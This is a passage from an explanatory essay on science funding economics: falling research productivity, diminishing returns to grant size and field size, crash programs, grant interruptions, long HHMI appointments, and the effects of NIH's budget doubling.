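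The company data are broader but cruder, because sales can grow for many reasons besides research. Bloom and colleagues also counted only decades in which a firm grew. Research productivity fell at 88% of the 469 firms they could follow across three decades.

Chips have the lowest β in the table, but their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's because chip density grew so much. With a β of 0.2, each doubling of density is only slightly harder than the last, but the industry went through more than twenty doublings. The economy's productivity hasn't doubled twice since 1948.

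A cut also lowers the level of knowledge more when β is small. With a β of 0.2, halving chip research would in the long run leave chips with about a thirtieth of the transistors they would otherwise have had. With a β of 3.1, halving all research would leave productivity 20% lower. The delays would be similar, though, at about 10 years for chip density and, if research effort grows at its postwar rate, about 13 years for productivity.

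### Falling research productivity is not falling progress

Chips improved just as fast in percentage terms at the end of the period as at the beginning, even though research productivity fell 18-fold. Growth equals research productivity multiplied by effort, and effort rose enough to offset the fall in productivity.

Crawford illustrates the definition with a sales team. Five salespeople each sell $1 million a year, and the company doubles every year. A year later, ten salespeople each sell $1 million, and sales are still growing 100% a year. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, the team's productivity has halved, because twice as many people now produce the same percentage growth. This correctly shows that the company needs ever more staff to keep doubling, although a sales manager would find it absurd to call that a fall in productivity.

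After a cut, a funder could make the opposite mistake and report a gain in efficiency while the field slows down. If λ is 0.75 and the funder halves effort, growth at first falls to 59% of its old rate, so growth per unit of effort rises by 19%.

### Percentages or absolute gains

Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, accepted that progress was getting harder on that measure but asked why it should be the benchmark. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show that the choice of measure can reverse the result. The number of transistors on a chip was rising more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If an idea is something that adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold instead of falling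 18-fold.

They add that Bloom and colleagues measure progress inconsistently. Crop yields and life expectancy have both grown roughly in a straight line, but the study measures growth in crop yields in percentages and medical progress in years of life. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose percentages because living standards have grown exponentially for more than a century. They argued that if straight-line progress already takes exponentially more research, exponential progress must be getting harder.

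The equation fits both descriptions of chips. With a β of 0.2, a constant number of researchers adds more transistors each year, but the percentage increase shrinks. The forecast for chip density is the same whether "harder" refers to absolute or percentage gains. For the economy as a whole, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at about 3, so even absolute gains are getting harder to achieve.

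### How good the measurements are

Guzey and colleagues have a stronger objection to the whole-economy figures, which rely on national productivity. US productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Technology did not go backwards in either case, so other forces must be able to outweigh its effect on productivity for decades. Slow changes in something other than research are a bigger problem for Bloom and colleagues, who rely on the long-run trend in national productivity, than for Fieldhouse and Mertens, who looked at how it moved after particular funding decisions.

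The count of chip researchers is also disputed. Most of the companies included also make products that have little to do with fitting more transistors onto a processor, such as sensors and power supplies. To test how much this matters, Bloom and colleagues used each company's patents to estimate how much of its research concerned semiconductors. Excluding counts based on Intel alone or on Intel and AMD, research productivity fell 8-fold using their narrowest count and 26-fold using their broadest.

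Guzey and colleagues then show that further assumptions could remove the remaining 8-fold fall. If half of the remaining research was irrelevant to chip density, the fall would be 4-fold. If the best engineers had also moved to software companies, leaving the average chip researcher with a quarter as many ideas, the fall would disappear. Dividing spending by pay is meant to correct for such changes in talent, but pay may not track talent closely. Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned only about 1.2 times the average graduate's salary at Hewlett-Packard in 1976.

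These adjustments are hypothetical, and Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. They also quote Romer, who said in 2018 that Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns. The size of the effect remains in doubt. If chip research had stopped growing, progress would have halved after 21 years by the narrow count and after 13 years by the broad count.

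### Harder ideas need not mean stagnation

Crawford agrees that ideas get harder to find but argues that progress need not slow as a result. If rising difficulty were the only force, growth would have been fastest in prehistory, when all the easy discoveries were available. Instead, growth sped up over thousands of years because more people looked for ideas and their tools improved. Holden Karnofsky disagrees in Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* and expects further stagnation by default.

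The equation supports Crawford's logic, since a positive β allows steady growth as long as effort keeps rising. The disagreement is about whether effort can keep rising. Jones points out that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of US growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from temporary gains such as more schooling and a larger share of people in research, so Jones expects growth to slow unless something new expands the supply of research. That might be talented people in countries and groups that have had little chance to do research, or machines that do part of the work.

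### Have ideas or institutions got worse?

Research productivity could also fall because universities, companies or markets work less well than they used to. Crawford considers this one of the most likely explanations, because these institutions have changed so much since the mid-twentieth century.

Patents offer one test, because they measure invention separately from its effect on the economy. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose. Firms' productivity continued to grow when their patents did, but the part of their growth that patents don't explain declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, citing an earlier version of the study, reports that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A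 patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The essay attributes slower growth to markets, where the most productive firms take business from weaker ones less readily than they used to.

This is a good reason to doubt that harder ideas explain all of the economy's 41-fold fall. It is weaker evidence that ideas are as easy to find as ever, because firms may be filing more patents for the same amount of invention. Sluggish markets also don't easily explain the fall for Moore's Law, where output is measured by the chip itself. Crops are less clear, because farmers may be slow to buy better seeds, and part of the research only keeps yields from falling as weeds and pests evolve resistance.

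The effect of a cut depends on why θ is falling. If past discoveries make research harder, a field that slows down also reaches the harder problems later, so a single halving of effort ends in a fixed delay. If institutions are getting worse each year, θ falls regardless of how much the field discovers. In the extreme case where β is 0 and λ is 1, halving effort would permanently halve growth, and the field would fall further behind every year.

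### Separating λ from β

Even with perfect measurements, national data could not separate the two exponents, λ and β, because effort and productivity both rose fairly steadily after the war, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for separating them, the 67 years of US data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. Their best estimates are 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, but each could easily be off by half. The ratio *r* is estimated much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that effort has some effect.

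Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical confidence, that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort as measured has no effect on productivity. Evidence that it does have an effect has to come from other sources, such as the comparisons of research areas that were lucky or unlucky at NIH's funding cutoff.

Uncertainty about λ affects some forecasts more than others. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their main value and 0.75 as a check. In a field whose effort has been growing 5% a year, a single halving of effort lowers the field's growth rate at first by 50% if λ is 1 and by 41% if λ is 0.75, but the long-run delay is 14 years with either value. If effort stops growing instead, the field's growth rate halves after 20 years if λ is 1 and after 27 if λ is 0.75.

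## When adding effort to one problem stops paying

National data can't pin down the duplication exponent λ, but studies of laboratories, fields and crash programs give a better idea of why it is usually below 1. The size of λ matters a great deal to anyone in a hurry:

| λ | Rate of progress with twice the effort | Rate of progress with four times the effort | Effort needed to double the rate | Total cost of finishing in half the time |
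|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 2 times | unchanged |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 16 times | 8 times |

The last column applies to a project with a fixed amount to find out. Suppose 100 researchers would finish in eight years, using 800 researcher-years. If λ is 0.5, finishing in four years would take 400 researchers and 1,600 researcher-years, twice the original total.

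With the same λ, an extra researcher adds half as much as the average one. An evaluator who assumes that new money will produce as much per dollar as a program's existing budget will expect twice the actual gain.

### Why returns fall

Teams working on one problem partly repeat one another's work. If each team independently has a 10% chance of solving it within a year, ten teams together have a 65% chance and twenty have 88%. The second ten teams cost as much as the first ten but add only 23 percentage points. They add even less if everyone tries the same approach, because then they tend to fail together. Rivalry can also lower quality. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models scientists competing to publish first and predicts that the most promising projects attract the most entrants, who then rush the work and do it less well.

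Some steps have to wait for others. An eight-year drug project might include two years of following patients in a trial and six years of work that extra staff could divide perfectly. Doubling the staff would cut the project to five years, and quadrupling it would cut it to three and a half, but no number of researchers could finish it in less than two. AI systems that do research face the same limit when they have to wait for an experiment to finish.

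Larger teams also need more coordination. A team of five has ten pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of fifty has 1,225. Splitting into groups avoids most of those conversations, but then somebody has to manage the groups. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), a review of 92 papers, cites a complaint from 1985 that the leaders of big biology laboratories were becoming managers with little time for research or for training students.

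A funder that keeps spending more on one topic runs out of good proposals sooner than a broad agency like NIH, because it has fewer strong applications to choose from.

### Laboratories and individual researchers

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the grants and publications of 374 Canadian university researchers. They plotted log output against log funding, so the slope is an elasticity. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, did much the same for 12,720 researchers in Québec. The table's last column converts each slope into the increase in papers that goes with a doubling of funding.

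| Study | Field | Researchers | Slope for papers | Extra papers with twice the funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortin and Currie | Animal biology | 126 | 0.40 | 32% |
| | Chemistry | 109 | 0.84 | 79% |
| | Ecology and evolution | 139 | 0.39 | 31% |
| Mongeon and colleagues | Health | 4,742 | 0.25 | 19% |
| | Science and engineering | 3,142 | 0.32 | 25% |
| | Social sciences | 4,836 | 0.19 | 14% |
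| The same, without outliers | Health | 4,570 | 0.40 | 32% |
| | Science and engineering | 3,082 | 0.92 | 90% |
| | Social sciences | 4,705 | 0.64 | 56% |

Every slope is below 1, but some depend heavily on a few outliers. In Québec's science and engineering, leaving out 60 outliers among the 3,142 researchers raises the slope from 0.32 to 0.92, which is close to constant returns. Those 60 include the 20 best-funded researchers, who received 40 times as much money as the rest but published only five times as much. Many of them were deans or heads of department, and they may have lent their names to applications while younger colleagues spent the money and wrote the papers. If so, the comparison understates how much research the money paid for.

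Fortin and Currie's slopes also depend on who is in the sample. Among animal biologists with more than about $25,000 a year in funding, the slope is 0.98 instead of 0.40. For citations, the slopes in the three fields range from 0.73 to 1.14, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1.

Their better argument for small grants is about chance. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to get 58% more citations than the best paper of a colleague with an average grant. But two average grants cost the same as one double grant, and the funder benefits from whichever of the two researchers does better. The well-funded researcher's best paper got 14% fewer citations than the pair's best, and the pair produced 20% more highly cited papers.

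Neither study can show what effect the money had, because funders favor people who already publish a lot. They also give more to expensive kinds of research, which makes money look less productive than it is. Fortin and Currie partly avoid the problem by following the same people over two four-year periods. Researchers whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more than before, and their performance in the first period was the best predictor of their performance in the second.

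Other studies mostly agree. Aagaard and colleagues' review covers 19 studies of grant size. Of these, 17 found that larger grants brought worse results, no gain, or proportionally smaller gains above some point. The other two found that larger grants went with better results, but did not check whether the gain tapered off. The turning point varies widely. At NIH's institute for general medical sciences, laboratories with more than about $750,000 a year published less than those with somewhat smaller budgets. At NIH's mental health institute, returns on basic research began to fall only when a single grant exceeded about $4.5 million.

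That agreement among 17 out of 19 is weaker evidence than it appears, because ten of the review's 24 empirical studies only correlated funding with output, without adjusting for other factors, and most studies measured research by papers and citations. Grants can also be too small to pay for the equipment or staff a project needs. Several studies in the review found the best results in groups of about five to eight people.

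None of these slopes is a good estimate of λ. They describe one researcher getting more money while everyone else's funding stays the same. If a field doubled the number of researchers and kept grants the same size, its output of papers might double even though each researcher's slope was 0.4. But two laboratories that make the same discovery publish two papers, so a count of papers misses the duplication that λ is meant to capture. The true λ for a field could therefore be higher or lower than the slopes in the table.

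### Falling returns do not make equal grants best

Researchers differ in ability, which is a reason to give some of them more resources than others. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a national survey to estimate how productive researchers believe they are, based on what they would give up for more resources. It finds that productivity is very unevenly distributed and estimates that dividing the existing budget better could be worth billions of dollars.

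A small example shows how uneven talent and falling returns work together. A funder has $5 million for two researchers. Each one's output rises with the square root of the grant, and Ann produces twice as much as Ben from the same amount:

| Ann's grant | Ben's grant | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $1 million | 5.0 |
| $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 4.7 |
| $5 million | nothing | 4.5 |
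| $1 million | $4 million | 4.0 |

The best division gives Ann four times as much as Ben. Equal grants lose only 5% of the possible output, but giving the larger grant to the wrong person loses 20%. A four-to-one split therefore beats equal grants only if the funder can identify the better researcher more than about three times out of four. NIH's reviewers would struggle to do that well among the top fifth of applications, so Bertolotti and colleagues see substantial gains in finding new ways to identify talented scientists.

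Similar evidence exists for whole institutions. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes a study of institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from NIH. The better-funded ones produced fewer papers and less citation impact per dollar. Yet Sampat reports that Chandra and Xu (2025) found that where scientists work strongly affects their productivity, and that concentrating money at the most productive institutions could be reasonable if efficiency were the only goal. These findings can both be true, since a scientist may gain from working at a leading university even if it already has more money than it can use well.

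### Large fields

A funder could avoid oversized laboratories by paying for more of them, but they would still compete for the same readers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for the effect of this competition in 90 million papers across 241 subjects. They call a paper disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the older work it drew on. The larger the field, the smaller the share of new papers that do this. Multiplying their estimated shares by the number of papers gives the totals:

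| Papers published in the field that year | Disruptive papers | Papers in the top 5% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

Larger fields produce more disruptive papers, but the increase is less than proportional. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year multiplies the number of disruptive papers by 4.8 (an elasticity of 0.68) and the number of the most disruptive ones by only 1.7 (an elasticity of 0.22). If the most disruptive papers account for most of a field's progress, very large fields have strongly diminishing returns.

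Chu and Evans propose two causes. Readers and reviewers overloaded with papers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors tie their work to famous papers. New ideas also arrive so quickly that none holds attention long enough to spread. In small fields, papers that reached the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to do so. In the largest fields, the few that reached it typically took less than a year, too little time for scholars to have found them gradually through other papers' references. Papers that are already highly cited stay that way, and when electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

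Citations are an imperfect measure of progress here because citation habits also change. Chu and Evans found that even veteran scholars cite the classics more when their field is publishing more papers. A new paper can then receive a lower disruption score without being less original.

Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field may have used up its easy discoveries. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but they could not rule out other causes. A forecaster needs to know whether size (measured by λ) or the loss of easy discoveries (measured by the difficulty exponent β) matters more. If size is the problem, moving some money to a neglected neighboring topic would raise the share of new ideas right away, but shrinking the field would not bring back easy discoveries that have already been made.

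### Moving scientists to a new problem

A funder that wants more work on a problem has to find people to do it, and scientists are slow to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied this using NIH competitions for research on topics the agency chose. Each set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as pediatric brain tumors. Myers measured how closely each topic matched scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied. When scientists pass up money for an unfamiliar topic, their choice helps indicate how much money it would take to get them to switch.

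Getting scientists to change direction is expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary for general readers, estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to shift the direction of their work by 30%. Shifts of that size are common, yet none of NIH's usual grants is worth that much. The money on offer had some effect on who applied, but familiarity with the topic mattered much more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile.

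Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had chosen, but both effects faded after four or five years. A temporary program may therefore produce a burst of papers on a subject without creating a lasting group of specialists.

The $4 million still pays for research. Myers concludes that targeted grants may more than make up for their extra cost because more productive scientists compete for them. But Sampat notes that the advantage of targeted grants over ordinary ones disappears after controlling for the scientist and the field. Those scientists would probably have done good work on something else, so part of the gain to the chosen topic comes at the expense of other topics.

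### When crash programs worked

Despite these costs, the United States achieved two very ambitious goals by concentrating its effort. During the Second World War, the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by Vannevar Bush, organized research for the military. Its medical projects led to the mass production of penicillin, malaria drugs and a flu vaccine (Gross and Sampat, 2021, *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*). The Apollo program landed people on the moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal.

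In both cases, it was clear what success would look like. The wartime medical committee based its priorities on the military's needs. It also paid for clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution, and helped research groups share their findings. Under NIH's later grants, by contrast, scientists mostly chose their own questions.

Much of the basic science already existed. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, and Bush stressed after the war that many wartime advances relied on earlier research. Apollo's engineers had to build enormous rockets and keep a crew alive, but they understood the physics of the journey before they began.

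The wartime program also paid for overlapping work on purpose. Gross and Sampat list redundancy, speed, and coordination among the aims that distinguish crisis research from ordinary research. Some teams tried to get more penicillin from mold while others tried to make it chemically. The chemical route did not work in time, but the mold did. Having several teams helps more when they try different methods, because one team's failure is less likely to mean the others will fail too. NASA examined several ways of getting to the moon and back before committing to one in 1962.

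None of this shows that the extra effort had a high return per dollar. In a war, finishing two years sooner may be worth doubling the total cost, so a program can succeed even with a low λ. Nobody can observe how quickly a penicillin program half the size would have produced the drug, or whether an Apollo program half the size would have reached the moon in 1972.

Studies of the wider economic effects of large research programs also don't show how much faster a problem is solved when more people work on it. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that OSRD's spending helped create local clusters of technology companies, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley) found that NASA contractors' research raised manufacturing output and employment in space-related industries, but by about as much as other kinds of government spending would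 have.

Wartime research also had hidden drawbacks. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran NIH's first grants program, wrote in 1946 that "promising bypaths often had to be by-passed", although such detours often lead to the more important findings. A country can draw on earlier basic science for a few years, but it will eventually need more.

Successful programs are also the ones people remember. Sampat points out that economists have done little work on other large medical programs, including the War on Cancer of the 1970s and a program to build an artificial heart. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2020) themselves caution against applying the wartime experience too widely. The two successes are best read as evidence that concentrating effort can work on a well-defined problem whose basic science is ready.

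### Can a problem absorb more money now?

The evidence suggests seven questions to ask before greatly increasing the effort on a problem. No formula combines the answers, and one bad answer can be reason enough not to go ahead. For example, if every team is waiting for the same two-year trial, adding more teams won't help much.

| Question | Signs that the problem can absorb more | Signs that it cannot yet |
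|---|---|---|
| Is the goal clear? | Outsiders could tell whether a project had succeeded | Funders keep redefining success, or count papers instead |
| Is the basic science ready? | The remaining obstacles are mainly scale, testing or engineering | Nobody can explain why the leading approach should work |
| Are there different approaches to try? | New teams propose methods that could succeed where others fail | New proposals repeat what existing teams are doing |
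| Can people work at the same time? | Tasks are separable, and equipment is available | Teams wait for the same trial, machine or result |
| Are there enough suitable people? | Qualified researchers nearby lack funding | Pay rises faster than staff numbers, or scientists relabel their old projects |
| Can the existing groups grow? | Small laboratories lack staff or equipment | Senior researchers spend most of their time managing and applying for grants |
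| Will anyone notice the results? | New findings change what other teams do next | Output rises, but everyone keeps citing the same old papers |

The first two questions matter less for exploratory research, which aims to identify the problems worth solving. Funders of such research have more reason to make many modest grants than to build one large program.

A shortage of people is easier to fix than a shortage of ideas, but training new scientists takes years. A funder with good projects but too few researchers can therefore pay for training first and expand the program as the new scientists arrive.

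## What interruptions, booms and cuts cost

A laboratory can lose a trained scientist in a month but need years to train a replacement, so two budgets with the same total can buy different amounts of research if one fluctuates more. Economists use the term "adjustment costs" for the losses that come from growing or shrinking. Newcomers need time to learn the laboratory's methods, and people who leave take their skills with them and leave experiments unfinished. Uncertain funding can also change what scientists choose to study, because someone whose money may run out in three years has good reason to avoid a project that needs six.

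The knowledge production function leaves out the losses from interruptions, booms and cuts because it assumes that a funder can raise or lower research effort at will and that a newcomer is worth as much as the person who just left. This is a fair approximation for slow changes, but it needs a correction for sudden ones. Studies of delayed grants, long appointments and abrupt cuts give some idea of how large that correction should be.

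### Gaps between grants

The mildest kind of instability is a funding interruption, in which a funder renews a grant but the new money arrives after the previous grant period has ended. More than a fifth of the R01 grants that NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018 had a gap of over 30 days, and half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days. Some interruptions happen because Congress rarely passes a budget before the fiscal year starts. Until NIH knows its budget, it keeps paying for grants already under way but holds back some new and renewed ones. Other interruptions start in peer review. Tham and colleagues estimate that each time a scientist has to revise and resubmit a renewal application, the chance of an interruption rises by 12 percentage points.

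To see what happens to the people involved, they combined NIH's grant records with payroll data from research universities and confidential US tax records. They listed everyone a laboratory had paid from its NIH grants in the year before its R01 expired, then followed those people for five years, wherever in the country they worked. They compared laboratories whose money came late with laboratories whose money came on time. NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, so the results show the effect of waiting for a grant, not of losing one.

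The sample has about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with more than one. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level:

| Group | Change in the share with no US earnings | Change in earnings among those who kept working in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Single-grant laboratories, everyone | +3.0 points | −20% |
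| Graduate students and postdocs | +6.1 points | −20%* |
| Faculty | +0.3 points* | −5%* |
| Technicians and other staff | +2.6 points* | −34% |
| Laboratories with several grants, everyone | −0.9 points* | −6%* |

Most of the people who leave are graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary training posts after their doctorate), while the professors who run the laboratories keep their jobs.

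Tham and colleagues describe the 3-point rise as almost 40% because they compare it with the increase that occurred even in laboratories with continuous funding. In those laboratories, the share of people with no US earnings increased by 8.1 points, from 4.2% just before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later. Compared with the 12.3%, the extra 3 points are a rise of about a quarter. The average interrupted laboratory had between eight and nine people, so the effect is about one more person with no US earnings for every four interruptions.

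About half of those extra people, and 70% of the trainees among them, were missing from the 2020 census and had probably left the country. Most also seem to have left research, since people who published nothing in a given year accounted for 2.6 of the 3 points. Some of them were technicians, though, who might not have published anyway. People born abroad were less likely than Americans to stop working in the US after an interruption, perhaps because many needed a job to keep their visa, but nearly all who did stop left the country.

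The fall in earnings shows that delays didn't push people into better-paid jobs in industry. Those who stayed in the US workforce became more likely to move to another university, but no more likely to move to a company. The 20% estimate is less certain than the 3-point estimate because it covers only people who worked in the US every year after the gap, and interruptions affect who is in that group.

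Late funding doesn't seem to have gone to worse laboratories. The interrupted single-grant laboratories had published more than the others beforehand, 12.4 papers a year against 9.1, and the results barely change in comparisons of grants with the same number of resubmissions. If disorganized professors were causing both the delays and the departures, people should also have left the laboratories with several grants, and they didn't.

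Oddly, gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the share with no US earnings by 4.5 percentage points, while gaps of more than 90 days raised it by only 1.1. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that most of the damage happens before anyone knows how long the gap will be. One laboratory head described a union contract that required six months' warning to staff whenever the next grant was not yet secure. Another recalled a technician who had taken a new job before the money arrived. David Cheresh, a cancer researcher quoted by Tham and colleagues, said that NIH's uncertainty affects how willing he is to hire.

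Spending records support that explanation. *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) measured monthly spending from NIH grants during the year before and the year after an R01 expired. In interrupted laboratories with one R01, spending began to fall before the grant ended. At its lowest point it was 94% below that of uninterrupted laboratories, and it took about nine months after the expiry date to catch up. Over the full two years it averaged 26% lower, equivalent to losing about six months of normal spending. Laboratories with several R01s kept their spending stable because they could move people from one grant to another.

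Tham also estimated the effect on publications, but too imprecisely to show whether there was one. An evaluator who counted only papers might conclude that interruptions are harmless.

### What it would cost to bridge a gap

In a commentary on these findings, Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* suggests that NIH lend single-grant laboratories up to six months of funding and deduct it from the renewal. The median single-grant laboratory paid its staff $13,900 a month from its grants, so covering those wages through an 88-day gap would take about $40,000. If such loans prevented every extra departure, NIH would advance about $160,000 for each one prevented.

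To bridge gaps between grants, NIH would have to lend money before knowing which laboratories will win renewals and repay it. Only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year. If NIH bridged every expiring grant, it would give much of the money to laboratories that never win a renewal, so it would have to pick the likely winners or accept a much higher cost per person.

Spreading the risk over several grants works better than a loan, but it conflicts with the case for small grants. Studies of laboratory size suggest that funders often get more papers per dollar by supporting many modest laboratories than a few large ones. If NIH did this, more laboratories would depend on a single grant, and more of their staff would be at risk whenever funding was delayed. A funder can avoid the conflict by making small grants longer, or by paying trainees through fellowships that don't depend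 on one professor's grant.

### Long and short horizons

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH awarded the grant but advised Capecchi to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing his funding would end if he had no strong results when the grant came up for renewal. He got them within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

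Few scientists would take that gamble. Suppose a safe project reliably gives one useful result every three years, while a risky project takes six years and has a 40% chance of giving a result worth ten of those. Over six years, the risky project is worth four useful results on average and the safe one two, so a funder should prefer the risky project. But a scientist who chose it and came up for renewal after three years would have nothing to show. Gustavo Manso's theory of innovation implies more generally that funders who want to encourage exploration should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

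*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested this idea with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder that chooses people instead of projects. HHMI usually appoints investigators for five years at a time. They can change direction whenever they like, and those it drops get two more years of money to wind down or find another funder. An R01, by contrast, pays for a specified project for three to five years, and reviewers expect results before they renew it.

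The study compared 69 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied mainly on NIH funding. It gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group. After appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, 55% more papers that reached the top 5% for citations, and nearly twice as many that reached the top 1%. They also published 35% more papers that ranked lower for citations than any of their earlier papers. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their earlier work.

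The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years after the appointments, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. If HHMI had judged its program after three years, it would have seen no benefit.

HHMI's results may reflect selection, since its jury looks for scientists who are about to do something important and may simply be good at finding them. The investigators were already publishing more in the years just before their appointments, and the study had to leave out four of them because no prize winner had a comparable record. After appointment, the investigators published 39% more papers of every kind and 35% more flops, which is roughly what one would expect if they had taken no extra risks. This weakens Azoulay and colleagues' argument that a jury that merely picked rising stars would not also cause more flops. The comparison is rough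 because the two figures come from different statistical methods, but the change in topics is better evidence of exploration than the flops are.

A bigger problem in applying the result is that HHMI's budgets are generous, and its investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. The study compares long, flexible, well-funded appointments with grants that are shorter, less flexible and less well funded, so it does not show how much of the difference is due to length. The findings make it plausible that security leads good scientists to choose bolder projects, but whether longer grants within a fixed budget would produce more breakthroughs remains untested.

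### Does stable money protect weak work?

A funder that commits money for a decade may keep paying for a project years after it stops being useful, and a scientist who can't lose the money may stop trying.

HHMI's record shows that long appointments need not be permanent. It dropped 15.5% of its investigators at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, so only about 61% passed both. Past achievements counted for little at the first review but heavily at the second, so a scientist had about ten years to produce something important and risked losing the appointment otherwise.

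Interruptions don't remove weak work. Reviewers had approved all the delayed grants that Tham and colleagues studied. The people who left were mostly students and postdocs, and their leaving had more to do with when the money arrived than with the quality of their work. Renewal decisions are better at removing weak work, but reviewers are poor at ranking good applications and may mistake unusual work for weak work. When HHMI investigators applied to NIH, its reviewers gave them worse scores than they gave the prize winners, although this may only mean that scientists with other funding put less effort into their applications.

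The more serious harm from long grants is to people who don't have one. Suppose an agency's grants all last four years and start at an even rate, so a quarter of its budget becomes available each year for new and renewed grants. If the legislature cuts the budget by 10% and the agency honors its existing grants, that money falls from 25% of the old budget to 15%, a drop of 40%. If grants last ten years, only 10% of the budget becomes available each year, and the same cut leaves nothing for new or renewed grants.

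When an agency guarantees individual grants but its own budget swings from year to year, the risk shifts to applicants for new grants, who tend to be younger. Long grants work much better when the agency's own funding is also committed for the long term. An agency can shift less of this risk to applicants by trimming existing grants a little, as NIH does when its budget is late, but that makes its guarantees less reliable.

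### The doubling of NIH's budget

The same arithmetic explains why a boom can end badly even if nobody cuts the budget afterwards. Take an agency with four-year grants and a budget of $100 million. The legislature doubles its budget over five years, in equal percentage steps, and then holds it level:

| Year | Budget | Money for new and renewed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $100 million | $25 million |
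| 1 | $115 million | $40 million |
| 2 | $132 million | $42 million |
| 3 | $152 million | $45 million |
| 4 | $174 million | $48 million |
| 5 | $200 million | $66 million |
| 6 | $200 million | $42 million |
| 7 | $200 million | $45 million |
| 8 | $200 million | $48 million |
| 9 | $200 million | $66 million |

In year 6 the agency has as much money as ever, but the amount it can award in new grants falls by 36%, because the rest of its budget is already committed to grants it made during the boom. If the number of applications stays the same, the same number of people compete for about two thirds as much money. The pattern then repeats every four years as each group of grants expires.

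In practice, the number of applications changes. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that when federal research funding rises, the number of new doctorates rises seven or eight years later. NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, so students drawn into medical research by the early increases would have been finishing around 2005 or 2006, after the growth had stopped.

In rough outline, universities expanded their medical centers during the doubling and hired many young researchers whose salaries depended on winning grants. Then the budget froze while prices kept rising, and a larger group of scientists had to compete for grants worth less in real terms. Tham and colleagues, citing Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), call the episode a boom-bust cycle. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* argues that the doubling produced no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research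 and made existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

The second half of that judgment is easier to accept than the first. Nobody knows how medical research would have gone without the doubling, and work that began in 2003 could take twenty years to reach patients. The doubling also left NIH with a permanently larger budget, so part of the gain lasted. But the episode does show that the effects of a budget increase depend on how fast the budget grows and what happens when the growth ends, as well as on how large it becomes. If Congress had spread the same increase over 15 years, the budget would have grown about 4.7% a year, and the end of growth would have cut the money for new grants by about 15% instead of 36%.

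### What sudden cuts do

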